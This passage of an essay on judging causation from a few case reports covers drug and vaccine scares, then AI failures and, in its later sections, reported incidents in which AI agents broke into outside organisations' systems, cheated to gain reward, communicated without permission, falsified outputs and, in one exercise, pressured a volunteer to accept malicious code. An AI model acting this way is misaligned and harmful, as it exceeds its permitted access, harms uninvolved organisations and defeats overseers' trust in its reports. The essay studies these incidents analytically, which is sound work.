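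Researchers could show that the claim was wrong without knowing about the misreporting. A Danish study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002 covered 537,303 children, of whom 82% had received the vaccine. After adjustment, vaccinated children had 0.92 times the autism risk of unvaccinated children (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). The risk also did not vary with time since vaccination, though it should have if symptoms typically followed within two weeks. Japan stopped using the combined vaccine in 1993, and the rate of autism diagnoses in one district of Yokohama kept rising among children born afterwards.

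### Fits after the whooping-cough vaccine

In 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London reported on 36 children, seen over 11 years, who had developed fits and other neurological problems after a vaccine against whooping cough and other diseases. The illnesses clustered in the first 24 hours after the injection, and the doctors inferred that the vaccine had caused them. They were specialists who worked carefully, and nobody has accused them of choosing the cases dishonestly. After television and newspapers covered the report, the share of British children vaccinated against whooping cough fell from about 80% to about 30%, and large epidemics followed.

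Fits are common in infancy, however, and babies have several injections in their first year. The government paid for the National Childhood Encephalopathy Study to find out whether serious neurological illness was really more common after vaccination. The study examined the first 1,000 young children admitted to British hospitals with such illness from 1976. Of these, 35 (3.5%) had received the vaccine in the previous seven days, compared with 34 (1.7%) of 1,955 healthy children of the same ages. The relative risk was 2.4.

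The study therefore found that illness was more likely in the week after the injection, but it provided much weaker evidence about permanent damage. Of the 35 children, 32 had been normal beforehand. A year later, 21 of these were normal again, nine had delayed development and two had died. The estimate of one case of lasting damage in 310,000 injections was based on a handful of children, some of whom might have fallen ill without the vaccine. In 1988 an English judge who had reviewed the evidence at length decided that it did not show that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

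Genetic research later provided an explanation for many of the cases. In 2006 *Lancet Neurology* published a study of 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on vaccination and whose first fit had come within 72 hours of an injection. Eleven had mutations in SCN1A, a gene for a channel that carries sodium into nerve cells. Such mutations cause Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that starts in the first year of life in previously healthy babies and then slows their development. An injection at four months can't cause a mutation that a child has carried from the start.

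The timing of the fits was still linked to vaccination. In a study of 40 patients with Dravet syndrome, published in the same journal in 2010, first fits peaked on the day of vaccination and the day after. The 12 patients in that peak had started having fits at about 18 weeks of age on average, compared with about 26 weeks for the others, but their intellectual development was no worse. Fever often sets off fits in these children and the vaccine often causes fever, so the injection probably brought forward an epilepsy that was coming anyway. The doctors of 1974 were right that the injection had triggered many of the fits, but mistaken in thinking it had caused the underlying disease.

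### Silicone breast implants

The claim against silicone breast implants began with even fewer patients. In 1982 Australian doctors described three women who had developed connective-tissue diseases (immune disorders such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis) after breast enlargement. Other cases followed, and it seemed reasonable that leaking silicone could provoke the immune system. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants largely to women having reconstructive surgery. Lawsuits multiplied, and the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

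About a million American women had breast implants by then. Connective-tissue diseases affect about 1% of women, so around 10,000 women would have had both by coincidence. The reported illnesses were also ordinary connective-tissue diseases, and they began anywhere from months to decades after the operation.

In 1994 a Mayo Clinic team reported a comparison of 749 women who had received implants with 1,498 of their neighbours who had not. Five women with implants and ten without developed one of the diseases, the same proportion in each group. There were so few cases that the confidence interval for the relative risk extended to nearly 3. A 1996 survey of almost 400,000 female health workers found a relative risk of 1.24, but it relied on the women's own reports of their diagnoses after several years of publicity. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the evidence did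 not support a link, and the FDA let the implants back on general sale in 2006.

Doctors were right about another harm from implants, and again they started with a single case. In 1997 two surgeons reported a woman with anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, next to her implant. This lymphoma hardly ever occurs in the breast. When Dutch researchers traced 43 women who had it there, 32 had implants, compared with one of 146 women with other lymphomas of the breast. The odds ratio is

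(32 ÷ 11) ÷ (1 ÷ 145) ≈ 422.

Case reports about the same product led to a wrong conclusion about a common group of diseases and a correct one about a very rare disease.

### Sound and failed claims compared

The table compares the main episodes on nine features that people have used to infer causes from cases. "Rare" means the harm is rare without the exposure, and "pattern" means a diagnosis or combination of signs distinguished the patients from those with ordinary illness. "Timing" means a short and consistent delay, "repeat" means evidence from dechallenge or rechallenge, and "trace" means physical evidence of the product in the injury. "Gradient" means the harm varied with the dose or with when it was given. "Reporters" means several doctors working independently, "exposure" means a reliable record of who was exposed, and "ended" means cases stopped once the exposure did. A dash means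 nobody could observe the feature or the evidence is missing.

| Claim | Rare | Pattern | Timing | Repeat | Trace | Gradient | Reporters | Exposure | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | | | | | | | | | |
| Thalidomide, limb defects | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Practolol syndrome | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | – | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Vinyl chloride, liver cancer | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
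| DES, vaginal cancer | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | No | Yes | Part | – |
| Growth hormone, brain disease | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | – | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Triamterene, kidney stones | No | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| RotaShield, blocked bowel | No | No | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, clots | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Natalizumab, PML | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | – |
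| **Failed** | | | | | | | | | |
| Bendectin, birth defects | No | No | Part | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MMR vaccine, autism | No | Claimed | Claimed | – | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whooping-cough vaccine, brain damage | No | No | Yes | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Silicone implants, connective-tissue disease | No | No | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | – |

Rarity and a distinctive pattern best separate the sound claims from the failed ones. Seven of the nine sound claims involved a condition that was very rare without the exposure, and none of the failed ones did. The other two sound claims had different evidence. The stones attributed to triamterene contained the drug, and investigators could be sure about RotaShield only after comparing vaccinated babies with unvaccinated ones.

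Close timing does not separate the sound reports from the wrong ones. Five of the sound claims lacked it because the harm took months or decades to appear, while the mistaken claim about the whooping-cough vaccine had it. RotaShield and the whooping-cough vaccine looked much alike at first, since a cluster of a fairly common illness appeared soon after each was given. Formal studies found that after RotaShield, the risk of a blocked bowel, which was itself the alleged harm, rose more than twentyfold in the critical days. After the whooping-cough vaccine, the risk of neurological illness rose only 2.4-fold, and most of the children recovered.

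Independent reporters and reliable records of exposure also do little to separate the sound reports from the wrong ones. Three of the four failed claims had reports from several doctors, though publicity had already told many of those doctors what they might see. Records of exposure were better for the failed claims about vaccines and implants than for thalidomide.

The table has little information on dechallenge and rechallenge, which doctors could seldom use. In published cases, a second exposure nearly always seems to confirm the suspicion. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of 713 cases, found that the illness returned in 182 of 190 rechallenges (96%). That share is probably too high, since doctors have less reason to publish a case in which nothing happened. Only two of the reports had information on all ten other causes that the reviewers looked for, and a patient with undiagnosed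 gallstones could have a second attack without the drug.

Finding a product in a patient's body is weaker evidence of harm if its presence does not explain the injury. Surgeons have found silicone in the tissue around leaking implants, but that could not explain why a woman's joints were inflamed.

Where there is evidence of a gradient in risk, it separates the sound reports from the mistaken ones, and so does an end to new cases after the drug is withdrawn. But both kinds of evidence usually come late. Nowack worked out the days of pregnancy when thalidomide harms the fetus four years after the drug left the market, and people who received pituitary growth hormone as children were still falling ill decades after doctors stopped using it.

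Rarity is not enough by itself either. Eight of Venning's 12 unconfirmed suspicions involved rare conditions, but each was based on only one patient. Among the many people taking a drug such as the antidepressant amitriptyline, one will occasionally develop a rare blood disorder by coincidence. The claims in the upper half of the table had at least a few similar patients, except for triamterene, where one stone made purely of the drug was enough.

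This comparison relies on episodes chosen and scored with hindsight. The sound claims are included because a few cases turned out to be enough to establish them, which favours rare conditions. The failed ones are famous because they led to lawsuits, epidemics or a scandal, and quieter mistakes are missing. Someone who didn't know the outcomes might also have scored some cells differently. In 1998, for example, a reader of *The Lancet* would have marked the MMR claim "yes" for both pattern and timing.

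For the same reason, the table can't show how often claims with given features turn out to be wrong. To find that out, researchers would have to list every claim from some period, score each one before anyone knew the answer, and then test them all. In 1982 Venning proposed a first step, a larger survey of first reports from 1964 to 1966 to see whether his criteria predicted later confirmation. The main obstacle is the lack of later studies to check the scores against. In the survey of 1997 reports, four out of five suspicions had none.

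## Do some AI failures show their own cause?

Some AI outputs contain evidence of their cause, as a kidney stone made of triamterene does. One example is an AI-generated picture with a photo agency's watermark.

When a failure is attributed to an AI product, the product's involvement is seldom in doubt. If a screenshot shows a chatbot giving a strange answer, the chatbot certainly produced that answer unless the screenshot is forged. The uncertainty is about which part of the system was responsible, just as doctors are unsure which part of an injection causes Nicolau's syndrome.

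### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model is a program that continues a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The calculation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Smith (2025) explained in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English judgment about an image generator, that weights start at random values and that training adjusts them as the model works through its data. The finished model doesn't store the data, but the data largely determine what it does.

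Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or software score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A company that offers the model to the public usually adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see. Serving software runs the model on the company's computers and picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model calculates, usually leaving out the least likely tokens.

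A bad answer can come from the training data, the feedback, the system prompt or the serving software, and the timing and spread of the problem can help tell these causes apart. Whatever a model learned in training stays with it wherever it runs. A change to the system prompt can affect every conversation in a product at once, and its effects should stop when someone reverses it. A serving fault may affect only some machines.

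### Thai characters in English answers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in how the company ran the models.

| Fault | What users could notice | Began | Fix or rollback | Models confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
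| Unlikely tokens given a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Likeliest token sometimes dropped | Worse answers | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

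Such a fault is hard to detect from complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that users normally dislike 10% of answers, and dislike half of those affected by the fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share of disliked answers rises from 10% to 10.32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 140,000 rated answers from before the fault and as many from after it. A user with one bad answer could not conclude that the fault caused it, since the fault would account for only about 3% of disliked answers, or 39% in the worst hour.

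Foreign characters are much easier to notice. If a Thai word appears in one English answer in a million when there is no fault, the chance that two or more of 1,000 answers contain one is about 1 in 2 million.

Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

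Engineers removed the fault behind the foreign characters after eight days, while the routing fault lasted 30 days before they began to fix it. The characters may be only part of the reason for the faster fix, because Anthropic doesn't explain how engineers traced the fault, and the two fixes came only two days apart. The faults differed more clearly in how certain Anthropic was about them. It gave exact dates for the foreign characters in each model. It confirmed the dropped tokens only in Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that fit the fault, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but it still reversed the change in all three.

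Reproducing a fault is similar to rechallenge with a drug, but engineers can usually repeat the test without hurting anyone. In this case, though, the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Failing to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 was therefore weak evidence that the model was unaffected.

The foreign characters do not identify one fault by themselves. Engineers had reversed the faulty change months before Anthropic published the system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, yet the card includes a case study of "unexpected language switching". A stray Thai word suggests that something is wrong with how the system chooses tokens, but engineers still need to find out what.

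Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes in its products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to the system prompt to give shorter answers. No single output pointed to any of these changes. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Several weeks of testing before release had found nothing, so this method works only with a test that is sensitive to the fault.

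### Grok's one topic

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. One was a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

Users had asked about unrelated subjects, so the cause was probably something their conversations shared. A serving fault was unlikely, because it would probably produce stray characters or poor answers rather than one coherent topic. Training could have produced the topic, but it appeared suddenly and stopped within hours, which fitted a change of instructions better.

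xAI gave that explanation two days later. It stated that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had got round the normal review.

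The replies are good evidence that the instructions had changed, but they can't show who changed them or whether that person had permission. Outsiders had to rely on xAI's account for that. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, which makes later changes easier to check.

Grok gave conflicting answers when people asked it for the reason. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported, but according to eWeek it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. The first answer matched xAI's account, but a chatbot's explanation of itself is weak evidence because the model produces it the same way as any other text. The explanation may repeat instructions the model has received, or it may be a made-up reason that fits the question.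 If CNBC asked after xAI had reversed the change, the instruction would no longer have been there for Grok to repeat.

Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder reported that xAI had not made clear whether the same change was responsible. Holocaust denial is common online, so a model could pick it up in training, and no one could tell from the reply alone whether the change had caused it.

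### Goblins

Habits from training are harder to trace, because developers use so much data and so many different rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a successful search for the cause of one such habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. A single goblin metaphor was not evidence of a habit, and even the increase did not show what caused it.

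The number of goblins grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared different groups of answers. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one labelled "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions, compared with that of all other responses, was

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high.

That is far above the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues suggested, but it does not show that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to produce the mentions of goblins. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

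OpenAI then examined the reward used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared the scores given to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores given to answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. Users' interests could not explain this, because the compared answers addressed the same tasks.

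The words had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing some of a model's answers as examples in later training, which can reinforce a rewarded habit. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

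OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. This fits the explanation, since removing the personality could not undo training that had already happened. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would be a stronger test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

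### A phrase with two origins

An odd output can have more than one source. In November 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, in a paper on treating waste water. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other papers, most of them with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" stood opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across both columns would have joined the words.

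Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found evidence of this scanning error in two papers from the 1950s. They also described a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, could be mistranslated as "vegetative electron microscopy". Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used that phrase in English.

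To find out whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. The researchers compared what they knew of the models' training data and judged that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

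The test shows that these models can produce the phrase, but not that one of them wrote any particular paper. The papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, so a mistranslation can produce the phrase without a modern chatbot. An author could also have copied it from an earlier paper. The completions also don't show which error the models learned the phrase from, because the faulty scans and the Iranian papers may both have been online. The phrase is still a good reason to look closely at a paper. The publisher Elsevier first defended its use in one paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the sample was bacterial cellulose, and later issued a correction.

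### Tokens that models could not repeat

In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some language models could not repeat certain tokens when asked, and responded with something unrelated. One of these tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp", gave their post its name. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explained that developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately, often from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A username that is common in the smaller collection can get its own token and then hardly ever appear in training, so the model never learns how to use it.

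Land and Bartolo searched for faulty tokens instead of relying on chance discoveries. Each token has its own set of weights, which look different if the token rarely appeared in training. They ranked the tokens by a measure of this difference, took the top 2% and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1%. To check the method, they tested all 49,575 tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. Of the 191 faulty tokens they found, 175 had been in the top 2%. The measure also closely followed how often each token had appeared in the training data.

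GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a vocabulary, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from that model's training text. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 faulty tokens among 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX, while OLMo, which was trained on different text, had 178 in the main results. The vocabulary alone therefore did not cause the faults. For models whose weights are not public, *AnomaLLMy* (2024) proposed searching for tokens that the model predicts with unusually low confidence.

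These searches don't depend on users noticing and reporting a problem, so they avoid the under-reporting that affects drug databases. But researchers could search this way only because they already knew what kind of fault to look for.

### The agency's watermark

Copied material in an AI's output is the closest equivalent to a drug found in a lesion. Stable Diffusion, an image generator associated with the company Stability AI, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that matches the user's request. Some of its early pictures carried a distorted watermark from Getty Images, a photo licensing agency, including one made for a user who had asked only for a "photo of two girls hugging".

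When Getty sued, experts on both sides agreed that its watermark appeared because developers had trained the model on images that contained it. A generator not trained on such images would not produce a particular agency's name unless the user asked for it. The experts could also infer from a watermark on a new scene that the training data probably held many different photographs with the same mark, because a model trained many times on one watermarked photograph would have memorised the whole photograph.

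The watermark doesn't show why the model reproduced it. The experts thought repetition in the training data was the most likely reason, and they cited a study in which models memorised images that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times. They could not say whether those numbers apply to watermarks. They also could not easily work out how often a watermark would appear, because that depended heavily on the user's request.

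Small tests did not settle the frequency either. Two experiments on version 2 of the model, with 1,000 and 525 prompts, produced only one image with distorted watermarks. Even if all 1,000 prompts had given clean pictures, the true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as 3 in 1,000. An article in evidence estimated that users of Stability's official channels made two million pictures a day, so that rate would mean up to 6,000 pictures with watermarks daily. The experiments did not persuade Smith, who found that at least one British user of version 2 had probably seen a Getty watermark.

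Removing watermarked images from the training data served as a kind of dechallenge. Smith found no evidence that ordinary users of two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, had seen watermarks after their release. She thought it striking that nobody had complained on Reddit. Because users had posted there about earlier versions, this lack of complaints is better evidence than a lack of reports from doctors who seldom report anything. But Getty's experiments still produced a few watermarks from the later versions, mostly by using Getty's own captions as prompts, so the filter had probably missed some marked images.

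### Oddities and grave harms

A Thai greeting or a misplaced goblin does little damage. Such outputs are easy to investigate because they make no sense where they appear, and developers can count them across millions of answers and reproduce them without risk. Behaviour that matters more to users may not look out of place. Anthropic says Claude tends to express more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, so two people asking about the same business plan in different languages could get quite different advice. According to The Decoder, the company listed several possible causes, including the amount and kind of training text in each language, but it has not settled on one.

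The most serious output described here has a less clear cause than the baseball reply. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text, and that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. If he is right, the training data and the instructions both contributed, and the output alone isn't enough to tell how much each did. The same problem is likely when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, because its logs may record every step it took but not which reward or instruction led to them.

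## Do rare severe AI failures share the features that let a few cases count?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. In 2026 several agents broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to their tasks. Doctors and families have also blamed chatbots for suicides and episodes of psychosis. In 2025 doctors described a man who had poisoned himself with bromide after consulting a chatbot.

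In each of these, an assessor has to ask whether the AI system caused the harm and, separately, why it behaved that way. Doctors accepted that practolol caused its syndrome long before anyone knew how, and an assessor can likewise be sure that an agent broke into a server without knowing why. The table uses the nine features from the comparison of drug and vaccine claims, and its scores concern only the first question. "Trace" here means a log or a transcript, and a dash means there is no evidence either way.

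| Feature | Agent intrusions | Suicide | Psychosis | Bromide poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare without the AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distinctive pattern | Part | No | No | No |
| Close timing | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Repeat | Yes | – | – | Part |
| Trace | Yes | Part | Part | No |
| Gradient | Part | – | – | – |
| Independent reporters | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| Record of exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
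| Ended with the exposure | – | – | – | – |

### Agents in other people's computers

A break-in is very weak evidence that an AI agent was involved, because people break into computers all the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists seven large Australian data breaches since 2022, including one that exposed the health claims of about 9.7 million people at the insurer Medibank, and mentions no AI agent in any of them. Like kidney stones, intrusions are too common to point to any one cause, so an investigator needs physical evidence from the particular case.

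Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had such evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion over a weekend and a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. That is about four a minute for three days, too fast for a person but not for an ordinary automated script. The company concluded from the way the actions fitted together that an autonomous agent was responsible. It didn't know which model the agent used, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one.

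The agents belonged to OpenAI and ran mainly on an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to unusual activity in the company's systems, and the next day they connected it with Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. Each company kept its own record of the same events, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

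There was some reason to doubt the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on agent transcripts examined by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, but the investigators saw no successful change to the main record.

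No victim reported the Australian case. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The later dates come from emails the government released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness four days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

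The intrusion at Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs reached the same company.

| Intrusion | Date | Developer found it | Victim learned of it |
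|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by itself |
| Three organisations (Claude models) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, from Anthropic |

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in its cases, and neither had noticed anything. So of the four victims for which we know whether they noticed the intrusion, only Hugging Face had. Four cases can't give a reliable rate, and developers who search their own records will find intrusions that the victims missed. Still, a regulator who waited for victims to report would probably have learned of few of these events, and victims who did notice an intruder would often have blamed a person rather than an AI.

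### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security problem and later as a result of how its models pursue difficult tasks. It named four patterns: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

The evidence about impossible tasks is the most specific. The agents were taking a test of 898 problems, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the attack. An unsolved problem was therefore

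(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is a gradient of the kind that supported the case against thalidomide, though agents also spend longer on hard problems and so have more time to go astray.

The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI found that complex cheating was rewarded and became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, but it says only that this may have contributed to the intrusion. Forlini (2026) reports a related problem in another incident (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). An agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the automated grader marked some of its answers wrong and others right. If cheating sometimes earns full marks, training will make it more common. But to show that a particular reward caused the intrusion, OpenAI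 would have to train a second model without that reward, as with the goblins.

Outsiders have so far been able to check little of this. The Decoder reports that METR has argued that a proper investigation should establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that it might take weeks or months. Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI limited the independent investigation to what the agents did, reasoned and shared, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

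OpenAI also had an early clue in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The skin and eye clinics that each saw part of the practolol syndrome had the same difficulty.

Anthropic explained its own incidents differently. Its instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the access open. The company therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That is convincing for the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic notes that three incidents with three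 models in different situations are not a controlled comparison.

### The missing rate

Neither company's incidents show how often an agent would do such a thing. Repeated runs can, because the investigator knows how many there were and no one else is acting in them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this information when it discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. It had run one security exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure a volunteer, who refused.

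| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

By the rule of three, the true rate for the other five models could still be as high as about 7%. If every run were independent, the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about one time in 60.

But the runs were not independent. AISI found that most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents found and used the public messages and accounts that agent had left. The ten runs may therefore amount to only a few separate failures, though the number is unknown.

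The rate also depends on the conditions. In some runs AISI had set up the exercise wrongly, so the agent believed it had no permitted way to succeed, but other agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. Anthropic's rate was six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's was one in 12. These rates measure different things, because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted actions short of a break-in. AISI's rate is good evidence that the behaviour can recur, but very poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

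### Suicide among a billion users

For suicide, the arithmetic is much less favourable. The World Health Organization estimated about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. If 1.2 billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that rate, the expected number in a year is

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000,

or about 300 a day, even if chatbots have no effect at all. The real figure depends on the ages and countries of the users, but it would be very large on any reasonable assumption. If all of them used a chatbot every week, every one of these deaths would follow a conversation within seven days, so close timing alone is no evidence.

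Evidence that a person talked to a chatbot about suicide also isn't enough to show that the chatbot caused harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. People already in danger may well tell a chatbot about it, just as people with an undiagnosed brain tumour take painkillers for their headaches.

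If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by even 1% across so many people, they would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year. Individual reports couldn't distinguish either effect from no effect.

Transcripts are better evidence than most drug reports contain, because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died in April 2025 aged 16, sued OpenAI that August and quoted months of his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it once advised him not to confide in his mother. OpenAI answered that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate. If the quoted messages are genuine, they show whether the system gave harmful advice, but not whether he would have lived without it. Under the WHO-UMC system, a case with such a history would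 probably be graded no higher than "possible".

Lawsuits are also selected evidence. Lawyers choose the cases and the passages to quote, and everyone in these cases used a chatbot, since that is why the families sued. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such claims, but companies settle for many reasons, and a settlement does not establish what caused the harm.

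Controlled studies have so far been too small to detect an effect on deaths. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have led to the heavier use. At the world suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among 981 people in four weeks is 0.007. A trial would need to be thousands of times larger to detect such an effect.

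### Psychosis and the chatbot's replies

Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, is more common than suicide. A pooled analysis of studies published in 2019 found about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 320,000 new cases a year among 1.2 billion users. The content of a delusion is also a poor guide to its cause. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century, and more recent patients have believed that satellites or websites were controlling them.

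Doctors have begun to publish individual cases, and each of these three had another possible explanation:

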